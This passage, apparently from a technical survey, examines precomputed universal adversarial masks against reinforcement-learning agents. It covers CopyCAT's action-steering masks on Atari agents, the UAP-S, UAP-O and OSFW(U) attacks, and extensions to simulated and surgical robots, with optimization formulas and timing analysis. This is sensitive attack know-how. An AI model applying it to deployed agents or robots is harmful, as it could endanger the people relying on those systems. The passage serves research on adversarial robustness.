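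The 2020 paper has a plus sign in front of α, which would reward larger masks because the attacker maximizes the expression. Hussenot and colleagues clearly meant a penalty. They describe α as a way of making the attack less detectable, and in 2019 they minimized a loss to which they added α times the squared length.

CopyCAT computes every gradient on frames with the current mask already added, so later steps can correct the mask if it overshoots on some frames. OSFW has no such correction. CopyCAT's goal is harder than that of the 2016 algorithm for image classifiers, which accepts any change of label, because each mask has to make the agent choose the same action on every frame.

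The recorded frames also differ from those the victim will see under attack. The older frames in each recorded stack are clean, whereas during the attack they will carry earlier masks, possibly for other actions. A steered victim will also visit parts of the game that it rarely reached on its own. In 2019 Hussenot and colleagues took precautions against both problems. They added random noise of up to 50 grey levels to the older frames during optimization, and they recorded 25 episodes played by the target policy as well as 25 played by the victim. The 2020 procedure omits both precautions and still works on frames outside the recording, so the mismatch was manageable on these games.

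The 2019 masks had no limit on how much a single pixel could change. One Space Invaders mask changed its most affected pixel by 75 grey levels, but its Euclidean length was the same as that of a mask changing only 22 pixels by 75 levels each, so most of it was close to zero. Hussenot and colleagues concede that these masks are visible and argue that they would not affect a human player, although they did not test this with players. The 2020 version limited the change to each pixel to ε and needed far smaller changes, of a few hundredths of the pixel range.

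### Steering the victim during a game

When a new frame arrives, the attacker gives the clean frames to the target policy, which picks an action. The attacker then adds the mask for that action to the newest frame and passes the altered frame to the victim. If the mask works, the victim takes the action that the target policy picked. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the attacker needs at most 18 masks of 7,056 numbers each.

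CopyCAT satisfies the read-only restriction, and the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights at this stage. But at every step, the target policy has to choose an action from the current state of the game between the arrival of a frame and the decision deadline. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), computing such masks takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes in advance and none afterwards. For CopyCAT, this omits one forward pass through the target network per decision. The attacker must also be able to read the video stream, while an untargeted mask can be added without seeing it.

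Reading the game state at every step also lets the attack adjust when a mask fails. If the victim takes a different action, the target policy chooses its next action based on the resulting state. A sequence of actions planned in advance would be out of date after the first mistake.

The attacker also needs a good target policy for the victim to follow. For Atari, Hussenot and colleagues could use published Rainbow agents trained by other researchers. An attacker who wanted to steer a delivery robot would have to train or program a controller for that robot, which may be harder than computing the masks. The attacker can do without a target network only in the simplest case, where the victim should always take the same action, such as doing nothing. That case needs only one mask, which is a universal perturbation in the strict sense.

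### Making DQN agents play like Rainbow

To test whether the victim follows the target policy, Hussenot and colleagues steered DQN agents towards Rainbow in three Atari games: Air Raid, Space Invaders, which has a nearly constant background, and HERO, a platform game whose scenery changes. They chose games in which Rainbow scores clearly higher than DQN, so a successful attack would raise the victim's score. Many kinds of interference lower an agent's score, but a DQN agent is unlikely to play as well as Rainbow by accident. They stress that they used the return only to measure how closely the victim's behaviour matched the target's, and were not trying to improve DQN.

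Hussenot and colleagues also measured the attack success rate, the share of steps at which the victim takes the target policy's chosen action. They averaged each result over five DQN agents trained from different random seeds, with 80 games per agent. The target was a single Rainbow agent. They used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that the agent cannot succeed by repeating a memorized sequence.

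With ε of at least 0.04 (about ten grey levels) and α below 10⁻⁶, CopyCAT consistently raised the victim's return to Rainbow's, and more than 99% of the victim's actions were those the attacker wanted. This held on HERO as well as Space Invaders, so the masks worked even when the background changed.

Hussenot and colleagues compared CopyCAT with a targeted version of Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack. The FGSM attack used the same Rainbow network to pick the target action, then computed a new one-step perturbation for each frame. To keep to the read-only setting, Hussenot and colleagues took the gradient only for the newest of the four frames. On Space Invaders, this attack controlled at most about 75% of the actions at any perturbation size. It did not bring the victim's return up to Rainbow's in any of the three games. Hussenot and colleagues plotted the results of both attacks against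 the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so CopyCAT's advantage does not come from a larger perturbation.

For a given ε, CopyCAT's masks have a smaller Euclidean length than FGSM perturbations because CopyCAT's optimizer can leave pixels unchanged. At ε = 0.03 and α = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the "do nothing" mask for Space Invaders had a length of 0.78. An FGSM perturbation with the same ε changes each of a frame's 84² pixels by 0.03, which gives a length of 84 × 0.03 = 2.52. However, this CopyCAT setting was weaker than those that reliably reproduced Rainbow's score, so a mask that gives full control would be longer than 0.78.

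### Why control over 85% of the actions was not enough

At one setting, CopyCAT controlled about 85% of the actions on Space Invaders, but the return never reached Rainbow's. The paper gives the budget here as ε = 5, which doesn't fit the scale of its other budgets. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that there seems to be a minimum success rate below which the behaviours do not match. The 2019 experiments with a new perturbation for every frame suggest a similar threshold, because the highest returns came from games in which more than 95% of the actions matched Rainbow's.

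Hussenot and colleagues do not explain the threshold, but the way failures compound could help explain it. If a manoeuvre, such as dodging a shot, takes ten correct actions in a row and failures are independent, an attacker who controls 99% of the actions completes it about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for an attacker who controls 85%. Although the target policy can react after a failure, it can't restore a lost life.

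The failures are probably not independent either. A mask is most likely to fail where the victim strongly prefers another action, and by Lin and colleagues' reasoning, those are often the steps that matter most to the score. The success rate also overstates how much the attacker controls, because DQN and Rainbow sometimes choose the same action without any attack, and on those steps the mask only has to not change the victim's choice. An 85% success rate therefore means the masks fail on more than 15% of the steps where the two policies disagree.

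An untargeted attacker may need to change only a few decisive actions, but one who wants the victim to play well in a prescribed way has to get nearly every action right.

### Why a stored mask can beat a fresh gradient

Surprisingly, a mask made for no particular frame controls the victim better than a perturbation computed for the current frame. The main reason is probably that more optimization goes into the mask.

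FGSM computes the gradient once, on the clean frame. That is often enough to displace the victim's top-ranked action, but a targeted attack has to raise one particular action above all the others. If the gradient changes along the way, a step that starts in the right direction may end where some third action ranks highest. A longer step does not fix this and can make it worse. CopyCAT recomputes the gradient after every small adjustment, and it can take as many steps as it needs because it computes its masks before the game starts.

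A fairer test of what the attacker loses by reusing masks would compare them with perturbations carefully optimized for each frame. The 2019 paper allows a rough comparison. On Space Invaders, attacks that took several gradient steps per frame nearly reached Rainbow's score with ε of about 1.5 grey levels, which corresponds to a Euclidean length of at most 126 on the 255 scale. The paper's stored mask had a length of 353, nearly three times as much, although a smaller mask might have worked too. So a mask that has to work on every frame probably does need to be larger than one fitted to a single frame, as the 2024 survey suggests when it calls universal masks less effective. CopyCAT beats the per-step attack that Hussenot and colleagues considered fast enough to run during a game, but their 2020 comparison did not include full optimization at every step, which they ruled out as too slow.

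### Attacking without the victim's weights

The version of CopyCAT described above needs the victim's weights to compute the masks. Hussenot and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which the attacker can query the victim but not see its weights, and has several proxy agents trained with the same algorithm. Kos and Song had found that targeted perturbations tend to transfer poorly between networks. Hussenot and colleagues hoped that universal masks would transfer better, since a mask that works on all frames presumably relies less on the details of any single frame.

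They computed each mask against random mixtures of the proxies. For n proxy policies π₁, …, π_n, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{o_t\in D,\;w}\Big[\log\sum_{p=1}^{n} w_p\,\pi_p\big(a\mid f(o_t+\delta_a,\;o_{1:t-1})\big)-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

where the weights w are positive, sum to 1 and are drawn at random, uniformly over all such combinations. (The minus sign again corrects the printed formula.) A fixed average of the proxies would let the optimizer find a mask that works on the average and on nothing else. Random weights push it towards masks that fool every mixture, in the hope that the victim behaves like one of them.

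For each action, the attacker computes 100 candidate masks from different random seeds and keeps the one that most often makes the victim pick that action. To test a candidate, the attacker takes four consecutive recorded frames, adds randomly chosen masks to the first three, and adds the candidate to the fourth. This is because the earlier frames in the victim's stack will also carry masks during a real attack, which the optimization ignores.

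Hussenot and colleagues tested this on one game, Air Raid, with four DQN proxies, a DQN victim and Rainbow as the target. The attack worked, but less well than the white-box version, and they call the result preliminary. The setting also favors the attacker, who knows the training algorithm, can train in the same environment and can query the victim as often as the selection requires. The experiment did not test whether the masks transfer to a victim trained with another algorithm.

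### An untrained network and a photograph classifier

DQN and Rainbow both learned to score highly in the same game, so steering one towards the other might be easier than imposing an unrelated behaviour. Hussenot and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an untrained DQN network with random weights. CopyCAT again made the victim follow Rainbow, but FGSM did at least as well on all three games. They conclude that untrained networks are easier to fool than trained ones.

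Hussenot and colleagues' own 2019 results make this doubtful. With a new perturbation for every frame, an untrained network playing Space Invaders needed ε = 5 grey levels to reach Rainbow's score, while a trained DQN agent came close at about 1.5. On HERO the untrained network needed 10. They wrote at the time that steering an untrained network seemed harder. The 2020 experiment shows that one gradient step is enough on a random network, perhaps because such a network is closer to linear than a trained one. It is weaker evidence that a competent agent can be steered towards a foreign goal. Testing that would require a victim trained for one task and a target policy trained for another.

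The last experiment attacks an image classifier instead of an agent. Atari frames are small and simple, and Hussenot and colleagues wanted to know whether their procedure would find a targeted mask for realistic images. They computed one meant to make VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, label any photograph "tiger shark". They drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set, optimized the mask on 80 of them for 200 passes, and tested it on the rest. With the mask, VGG-16 labeled 90% of the 80 images and 88.44% of the others "tiger shark".

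Eighty images are few for a network with 1,000 labels, and the small difference between the two rates means that the mask hardly depends on the images used to compute it. Hussenot and colleagues do not give the size of this mask, so the result can't be compared with the 78.3% fooling rate that the 2016 algorithm reached on the same network. They also tried only one label, and some labels may be much easier targets than others. They suggest that universal masks should be easier to find for larger images. This follows from the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but a single test is not enough to confirm it.

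### When there is no list of actions

CopyCAT needs a finite list of actions, since it stores a mask for each. A robot arm moves its joints by continuous amounts, so an attacker would have to prepare masks for directions of movement instead. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tried something close to this on a surgical robot in the laboratory. The policies had learned by imitating a human operator, not by reinforcement learning. If a is the action that the policy would take on the clean image and a′ its action on the altered one, the attacker looks for the mask that minimizes

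$$\|a'-(a+b)\|_2^2$$

on average over the recorded training images, where b is the shift that the attacker wants in each joint. The mask stays the same for the whole run and there is no target policy, so the attacker pushes constantly in one direction instead of choosing a new action at each step.

When the robot had to pick up a piece of foam and drop it into a container, the fixed mask barely steered the arm. It moved the targeted joint further in the chosen direction by 0.2% to 0.7% of the joint's normal movement, depending on which of three network designs the policy used. A trained generator, which computes a new perturbation for every frame and is allowed to change the image more, reached 1.9% to 4.6%. PGD, also recomputed at every frame, reached 0.8% on one design and pushed the joint slightly the wrong way on the other two.

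The fixed steering mask reduced task success more than these shifts would suggest. In ten trials per combination, the three policies completed the task 9, 9 and 7 times without an attack, and 8, 5 and 3 times with the mask. The mask considerably disrupted two of the policies without making the arm go where the attacker wanted.

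## 2021–2022: one mask for every state of every episode

CopyCAT needs a mask for each action, a target policy to choose among the masks, and a view of the game at every step. An attacker who only wants the agent to play badly can do without the target policy and the view of the game, and add the same precomputed perturbation to every state of every episode. In *Real-time Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), Tekgul, Wang and colleagues studied three ways to compute this perturbation. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues published a version with a longer title at the computer security conference ESORICS in September 2022, adding experiments on two simulated robots.

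The three attacks differ in how the perturbation treats the four stacked frames and in how the attacker computes it:

- UAP-S, where S stands for state-agnostic, has a separate pattern for each of the four positions in the stack. The set of four patterns stays the same for every state.
- UAP-O, where O stands for observation-agnostic, adds a single pattern to every frame.
- OSFW(U) averages gradients, as OSFW does, but over an episode recorded in advance. It also has four patterns.

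All three assume white-box access. The attacker cannot reset the game, return to an earlier moment or make the agent wait. Tekgul and colleagues added the masks after converting the frames to greyscale and shrinking them, so their attacker works inside the agent's software. A mask shown on the game's screen would have to remain effective after the shrinking.

### Recording an episode and keeping the critical states

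The attacker records every state in one full episode of the victim's play. The attacker also copies the victim's weights into a second network and does all later computation on this copy, while the victim plays on undisturbed.

Many of the recorded states resemble the moment in Pong when the ball is far from the paddle and the choice of action hardly matters. A mask fitted to them would spend part of its small budget on changes that cost the victim nothing. UAP-S and UAP-O therefore use only the critical states, those for which

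$$\operatorname{Var}_{a}\big[\operatorname{Softmax}(Q(s,a))\big]\ \ge\ \beta$$

The softmax function converts the Q-values into positive numbers that sum to 1. The threshold β is the average of the left-hand side over the whole recording, so a state counts as critical if its variance is at least average. For PPO and A2C agents, the 2021 version replaces the Q-values with the logarithms of the action probabilities, so the softmax returns the probabilities themselves.

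Xiao and colleagues had ranked states by the variance of the raw Q-values, which can favour the wrong states. A state with Q-values of 10, 10 and 0 ranks above one with 10, 4 and 4, although switching from the first action to the second lowers the expected return only in the latter. After the softmax, the variances are about 0.06 and 0.22, which corrects the order. The variance of the probabilities is largest when one action has nearly all of the probability, and changing the action is more likely to reduce the return substantially in such states.

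This filter only affects the data the attacker uses to compute the mask. During the attack, the mask is added to every frame. Tekgul and colleagues expect it to change the action mostly in critical states and to go unnoticed in trivial ones.

### UAP-S: the image algorithm applied to states

The search for UAP-S follows the 2016 algorithm for image classifiers, with critical states in place of images and actions in place of labels. The mask r has 28,224 entries. For each critical state where r does not yet change the victim's action, DeepFool finds a small addition Δr so that r + Δr does.

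DeepFool works with gaps between Q-values. Let a_m be the action the victim chooses in the clean state and a_l the rival action whose boundary is closest. For the perturbed state s*, DeepFool computes

$$Q'=Q(s^*,a_l)-Q(s^*,a_m),\qquad w=\nabla_s Q(s^*,a_l)-\nabla_s Q(s^*,a_m),\qquad \Delta r=\frac{|Q'|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

Here |Q'| is the rival's deficit, and w is the direction in which the deficit shrinks fastest. If the deficit is 0.3 and a move of length 1 along w would reduce it by 1.5, the push has length 0.2. DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

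The attacker then adds Δr to the mask and cuts any entry that has grown too large back to the budget:

$$r\ \leftarrow\ \operatorname{sign}(r+\Delta r)\cdot\min\big(|r+\Delta r|,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

This is the projection that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use when the limit applies to each pixel. The corresponding line of pseudocode in the ESORICS paper contains a misprint that, taken literally, would discard the size of the update DeepFool computes, so Tekgul and colleagues almost certainly meant and ran the projection above.

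The search stops once the mask changes the victim's action in 95% of the critical states. These states come from a single episode, whereas the image algorithm used 10,000 photographs. The mask therefore has to work in all the other episodes too, which is easier when episodes resemble one another.

In the read-only setting, an attacker using four patterns has to keep count of the frames. Tekgul and colleagues describe victims that build a new state from every four frames, choose an action and repeat it until the next state is complete. Each frame therefore belongs to one state and has one position in it, so the attacker can add the four patterns in turn as the frames arrive. Losing count by one frame would put every pattern in the wrong position.

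Some agents, such as those of Mnih and colleagues, use stacks of frames that overlap from one decision to the next. To attack them with UAP-S or OSFW(U), an attacker would have to change the pattern on frames the agent has already stored, which the read-only setting rules out. UAP-O avoids this problem because it uses the same pattern in all four positions of the stack.

### UAP-O: averaging over the four frames

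To obtain UAP-O, the attacker looks for the mask closest to the UAP-S mask that has the same pattern in every position:

$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \|r-\tilde r\|_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde r_1=\tilde r_2=\dots=\tilde r_N,\quad \|\tilde r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

with N = 4 frames. Tekgul and colleagues build this condition into each DeepFool step. They keep the size factor |Q'|/‖w‖² and replace the direction w, which has a part w_k for each frame, with a single pattern x for all the frames. The best x minimizes the sum of the squared distances ‖w_k − x‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ(w_k − x) = 0, so x is the average of the four parts, and the step becomes

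$$\Delta\tilde r=\frac{|Q'|}{N\,\|w\|_2^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k$$

DeepFool adds this pattern to each of the four frames.

The restriction weakens each step. In the linear approximation, a UAP-S step closes the whole gap |Q'|. A UAP-O step closes only a fraction of it:

$$\rho=\frac{N\,\|\bar w\|_2^2}{\sum_{k}\|w_k\|_2^2}$$

where w̄ is the average of the four parts. The fraction is 1 if the network responds to all four frames in the same way, and smaller the more its responses differ. DeepFool can make up for a small fraction by taking more steps, but the mask then reaches its budget sooner.

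The four parts would cancel completely, making ρ zero, if the choice between two actions depended only on how a pixel changes from one frame to the next, because adding the same number to every frame leaves the difference unchanged. A UAP-O mask resembles a stationary object in the network's input. A UAP-S mask can differ between frames and so imitate movement, which may matter in games where the agent has to judge the speed of a ball.

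### OSFW(U): one average, no corrections

OSFW(U) uses the OSFW formula, with the recorded episode D in place of the first k frames of the current one:

$$r=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\nabla_s J(\theta,s,a_s)\Big)$$

where a_s is the action the victim chooses in state s. A single set of patterns then serves all later games, and the victim has no undisturbed frames at the start. As in OSFW, the attacker never tests the mask, whereas the DeepFool search revises it until it works.

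### Scores of undefended Atari agents

Tekgul and colleagues trained nine victim policies, one for each combination of three games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway) and three training algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C). In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road as often as possible. All nine policies use the network design of Mnih and colleagues. The researchers compared the three precomputed attacks with OSFW, FGSM at every step, and random noise as a control. They tested perturbation budgets up to 0.01 and averaged the return over ten episodes with different random seeds.

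Random noise did not lower the return significantly in any pairing. FGSM at every step was the strongest attack, and UAP-S came second in almost every pairing. From ε = 0.004, about one grey level out of 255, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine pairings. UAP-O was about as strong as OSFW and OSFW(U), and Tekgul and colleagues consider it effective from 0.006. Tekgul and Marchal point out that FGSM has to rewrite the frames in the victim's memory, and the comparison favours FGSM by allowing this.

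At ε = 0.01, every attack except random noise destroyed the performance of all the agents but the PPO agent playing Freeway. The DQN and A2C agents collapsed on Freeway, and the PPO agents collapsed on the other games, so neither the game nor the algorithm alone explains this resistance. Only one network was trained for each pairing of game and algorithm, so a quirk of that network is as likely an explanation as any other.

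The 2021 version gives exact scores for the DQN agent on Freeway, which scores 34.0 without an attack.

| Attack on the DQN agent, Freeway | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, new perturbation at every step | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UAP-S | 8.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| UAP-O | 13.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| OSFW, recomputed in each episode | 25.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 27.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

At ε = 0.005, the DeepFool masks do far more damage than the averaged gradients. At 0.01, OSFW(U) does slightly better than UAP-S, probably because it moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while UAP-S changes many pixels by less. The larger total change would make up for a poorer direction at the higher ε, whereas the choice of direction would matter more at the lower one. In pictures of the perturbations at ε = 0.01, the UAP-S mask is the faintest in Pong and most pixels of an FGSM perturbation are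 at the limit, which is consistent with this explanation. Tekgul and colleagues conclude that UAP-S is harder to detect for a given ε.

The scores also show the disadvantage of OSFW's undisturbed start. At ε = 0.02, the agent scored exactly 1 point in each of the ten games under OSFW, which is consistent with one crossing before the pattern was ready and none afterwards. It scored 0 under OSFW(U), which was active from the first frame.

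In Pong, the DQN agent lost all ten games under each of the five attacks at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.005, the 2021 version of the paper reports average returns of −21.0 for UAP-S and −4.6 for UAP-O, whose results varied widely between games. The ranking of the attacks on Pong at small budgets is uncertain, however, because the 2021 version attributes an average return of −20.0 with a standard deviation of 3.0 at ε = 0.01 to UAP-S, while the 2022 version attributes the same result to OSFW.

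A mask can ruin an agent's score without changing most of its actions. In some episodes of Freeway, the attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the actions, fewer than in the other games. The attacker's target of 95% applies to the critical states of one recorded episode, and the victim spends much of a game in other states. In Breakout, a few wrong moves can greatly lower the score because an agent that misses the ball soon runs out of lives. Tekgul and colleagues found that attacked episodes of Breakout often ended very quickly.

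### Agents that see one frame at a time

The 2021 version also tests two undefended DQN agents that another group had trained as a baseline for its work on robust agents. These agents receive one frame at a time instead of four, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack on them.

| Game and ε | No attack | FGSM at every step | UAP-O | OSFW | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.005 | 21.0 | −20.4 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
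| Pong, 0.01 | 21.0 | −20.7 | 0.2 | −12.8 | −12.3 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 5.5 | −20.5 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.005 | 33.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In Pong at the smallest budget, the agent still wins almost every point under all the reused patterns but loses almost every point under FGSM. This is the study's clearest example of an attack losing strength by reusing one perturbation. UAP-O does not get steadily stronger as the budget grows. Under UAP-O, average scores of 0.2 and 5.5 have standard deviations of 12.5 and about 16, so the agent won some games comfortably and lost others badly under the same mask.

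The four-frame DQN agent was much easier to beat with a fixed mask at these budgets, possibly because it has more inputs. Its four frames contain 28,224 values, compared with 7,056 in a single frame, so small changes to each value can add up to a larger effect. However, the two agents come from different groups and were trained with different code, which could also matter.

Freeway shows the opposite result. All the reused masks leave the agent with at most 1 point at ε = 0.005, while FGSM leaves it with 5.8. An FGSM perturbation pushes the victim away from its preferred action, but the action it takes instead can vary from state to state. A fixed mask is more likely to push the same way each time. If it pushes towards standing still or walking back, the chicken never gets across. In Pong, a paddle that drifts steadily in one direction may still hit some balls. This explanation is a guess,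 because Tekgul and colleagues do not record which actions the masks produced.

### Why Atari games suit a reused pattern

Consecutive frames in Atari games are nearly the same, and a trained agent plays each episode in much the same way. Tekgul and colleagues argue that OSFW and OSFW(U) depend on this similarity. They expect both attacks to weaken in less controlled environments, where recorded gradients are less informative about later states. They expect UAP-S to depend less on the similarity.

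To check this, they applied OSFW(U) to VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier whose input photographs have little in common. With a budget of 10 on the 255 scale, OSFW(U) changed the label of at most 30% of the validation images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached 78% on the same network with the same budget, using their 2016 algorithm, which corrects the mask repeatedly. Averaging gradients once, without testing the result, therefore seems to be a poor way to find a mask for varied inputs.

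The figures come from two papers, and the 78% mask was computed from 10,000 images, so some of the gap may reflect the amount of data. A photograph classifier also differs greatly from an agent in a changing environment, because it has 1,000 outputs instead of a handful and its mistakes do not affect what it sees next. CopyCAT offers some more relevant evidence, since its masks kept control of the victim on HERO, whose scenery changes, though the attacker also corrects those masks repeatedly. UAP-S and UAP-O were tested on only three games, all with fixed backgrounds, so their advantage in varied environments is extrapolated from photographs.

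### Robots without a list of actions

DeepFool looks for the nearest rival action, so it needs a finite list of actions. A simulated robot's policy has no such list because it sets a force at each joint. Almost any perturbation changes these forces a little, so an attacker needs another way to tell whether a change is harmful.

Tekgul and Marchal's solution was to use the value function V(s), the estimate of future return that Kos and Song had used to time their attacks. The critic network computes this value, and the actor network chooses the actions. The modified search looks for a mask that lowers V(s + r) across the recorded states, so that the victim's critic underestimates future return. One condition in the published pseudocode appears to be reversed. The search should revise the mask on states whose value has not yet fallen enough, and skip the others. For both UAP-S and UAP-O, the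 attacker still records states, adds up the pushes and cuts the mask back to the budget.

The test covered two MuJoCo tasks: Walker2d, a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, and Humanoid, a three-dimensional body with arms and legs. The universal masks lowered the return, and Tekgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks extend to continuous control with the same efficiency. The attacks are as efficient at run time, still needing one addition per input, but the perturbation budget had to rise to about 0.2, twenty times the largest value in the main Atari comparison.

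The critic is probably a large part of the reason. It guides the training of the actor, but at run time the robot moves as the actor decides, and a mask that only misleads the critic changes nothing. For small perturbations,

$$V(s+r)\approx V(s)+r\cdot\nabla_s V(s),\qquad \pi(s+r)\approx\pi(s)+J_\pi(s)\,r$$

where π(s) is here the vector of joint forces, and the matrix J_π(s) describes how the forces respond to each input value. The search makes r·∇V as negative as possible. Nothing in it makes J_π r large, or makes the resulting change of forces harmful. The attack works to the extent that both networks react to the same features. For example, if a mask makes an upright walker look to the critic as if it were toppling, the actor may see the same thing and make a correction that throws the robot off balance. With discrete actions, DeepFool tests directly whether the chosen action has changed.

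Instead of a screen, Walker2d's policy receives 17 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds, and Humanoid's receives 376. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs, so a robot with 17 inputs should tolerate larger changes to each than a policy that reads a screen. The units also differ. An ε of 0.2 limits changes in joint readings rather than brightness, so the factor of twenty does not measure how much more robust the robots are.

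Pan and colleagues needed a much smaller budget on HalfCheetah, another MuJoCo robot, where a single pattern computed with estimated gradients removed most of the return at ε = 0.01. The comparison is loose because the robot and training algorithm were different and the inputs may have been scaled differently, but it suggests that the large budget for Walker2d and Humanoid is partly due to the attack method.

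A more direct method is to fit the mask to the actor's output. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that learn a predictive model of their environment from images, describes a fixed mask of this kind under the name UAP-RL:

$$\delta^{u}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\delta;o)\big]$$

The loss 𝓛 measures how far the mask moves the policy's output from its output on the clean observation. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and works for both discrete and continuous actions. The attacker draws small batches of recorded observations. For each batch, the attacker averages the gradient of the loss, moves every pixel of the mask by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the mask to the budget.

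The pseudocode starts the mask at zero, where a KL loss for a fixed policy is at its minimum and so has zero gradient. With that loss, the procedure as written would never change the mask, so an implementation needs a small random start or some randomness in the policy's output. The objective also favors any large change in the action, whether or not it lowers the agent's reward, so it has the opposite weakness to an attack on the critic.

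## What computing in advance saves: time, access and effort

On most of the Atari agents, FGSM at every step did more damage than a stored mask with the same budget, so an attacker needs another reason to choose a mask. Tekgul and Marchal argue that masks work in real time without altering the victim's memory. In their timings, masks were very fast, but FGSM was also fast enough for real-time use.

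### The decision deadline

Tekgul and Marchal calculate the time an attacker has for altering each input as

$$T_{\max}=\frac{1}{\text{frame rate}}-\text{response time}$$

where the response time is how long the victim takes to run its network on the current state and carry out the action. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, which leaves 16.7 milliseconds between frames. The DQN agent playing Pong responds in about 0.4 ms, so its decision deadline is 16.3 ms.

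The table gives the average times on a computer with a Quadro P5000, a graphics card from 2016. For the two simulated robots, a state contains only one observation, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack.

| Victim | Deadline | Adding a stored mask | FGSM, per decision | OSFW, per episode | Preparing UAP-S | Preparing UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.3 s | 36.4 s | 138.3 s |
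| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 7.0 s | 41.9 s | 138.3 s |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 0.027 ms | 2.1 ms | 7.2 s | 11.4 s | 55.5 s |
| Walker2d, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.029 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.02 s | 8.8 s | same |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.024 ms | 0.35 ms | 0.02 s | 35.9 s | same |

Preparing OSFW(U) takes as long as OSFW takes in each episode. The UAP-O figures for DQN and PPO are identical, including the standard deviation of 25.1 seconds, so one of them is probably a copying error.

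Adding a mask in Pong is 50 to 80 times faster than computing an FGSM perturbation. However, FGSM uses only 8% to 13% of the time available, so the extra speed does not make an attack more feasible.

Masks do have a speed advantage over attacks that take many gradient steps. If each step of PGD takes as long as one FGSM perturbation, about 12 steps fit into the deadline for the DQN agent and 7 for the other two Pong agents. The attack by Lin and colleagues uses a slower optimizer and would have to meet the same deadline, and Tekgul and Marchal class it as too slow. They also object that iterative attacks must query the agent with several altered versions of a state and reset the environment. This objection applies less to an attacker with white-box access, who can test perturbations on a copy of the network without interacting with the game.

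In Pong, OSFW takes 5.3 seconds to compute its perturbation, more than 300 times as long as the deadline allows. Tekgul and Marchal calculate that if the game keeps running during this time, the attacker misses 102 states on average, or nearly seven seconds of play. The delay seems to come from the implementation rather than the method, because 5.3 seconds is enough time to compute about 4,000 FGSM gradients, and Xiao and colleagues obtained strong patterns from 10 to 160 frames. An attacker could compute each gradient as its state arrives, keep a running sum, and have the pattern ready almost immediately after the last state. On the two robots, OSFW is late by only two or three steps.

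The deadline is calculated, and the experiments did not enforce it. An Atari emulator advances only when the program steps it to the next frame, so a slow attack is at no disadvantage in a simulated game. The deadline would matter for an agent connected to a live video feed or a moving robot.

### What FGSM has to overwrite

The stronger argument against FGSM is that it breaks the read-only restriction. The four frames of a state reach the victim about 17 ms apart, and the attacker cannot start computing the perturbation until the last one arrives. By then the victim has already stored the first three, which account for 21,168 of the perturbation's 28,224 numbers. A mask avoids this because the attacker knows all of it before the first frame arrives.

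An attacker with read-only access could adapt FGSM by perturbing only the newest frame, as Hussenot and colleagues did in their comparison with CopyCAT. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, this loses about three quarters of the effect if the network weighs all four frames equally. The attacker could also hold back the first three frames until the fourth arrives, but the attacker that Tekgul and Marchal consider realistic must not delay the task.

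A more promising option is to compute the perturbation for one state and add it to the frames of the next. The computation takes 1.3 ms and the next frame is more than 15 ms away, so the perturbation is ready in time and the attacker never has to change a stored frame. Kos and Song successfully reused a perturbation for nine more frames, which suggests that this attack could work in Pong. Tekgul and Marchal did not include such an attack in their comparison, so their results rule out standard FGSM for a read-only attacker but not every attack that keeps computing during the game.

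The access argument does not apply when a state contains a single observation. Tekgul and Marchal still say that FGSM needs write access to the memory of the Walker2d and Humanoid agents, but those agents' states contain no older observations to rewrite. FGSM was the strongest attack on Humanoid, while UAP-S did more damage than FGSM on Walker2d at ε = 0.12 and above. Only FGSM hurt the DQN agent that plays Pong from single frames at ε = 0.005, so an attacker who can run FGSM there has little reason to use a mask.

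A mask still requires less of the attacker while the agent is running. With FGSM, the attacker needs the victim's weights, the current observation and a processor fast enough to compute the gradients at every decision. Jin and colleagues describe the same requirements for PGD against their surgical robot. An attacker with a mask needs only a way to add it to the input, except in CopyCAT, where the target policy must also receive observations of the game. A printed pattern can remove even the need to add a mask to the input. In *DRIFT* (2026), the attacker uses a robot policy's weights to optimize one patch, then places it in the camera's view. The patch stays the same across tasks, scenes and episodes, and the attacker needs no further access to the model.

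### When the preparation pays for itself

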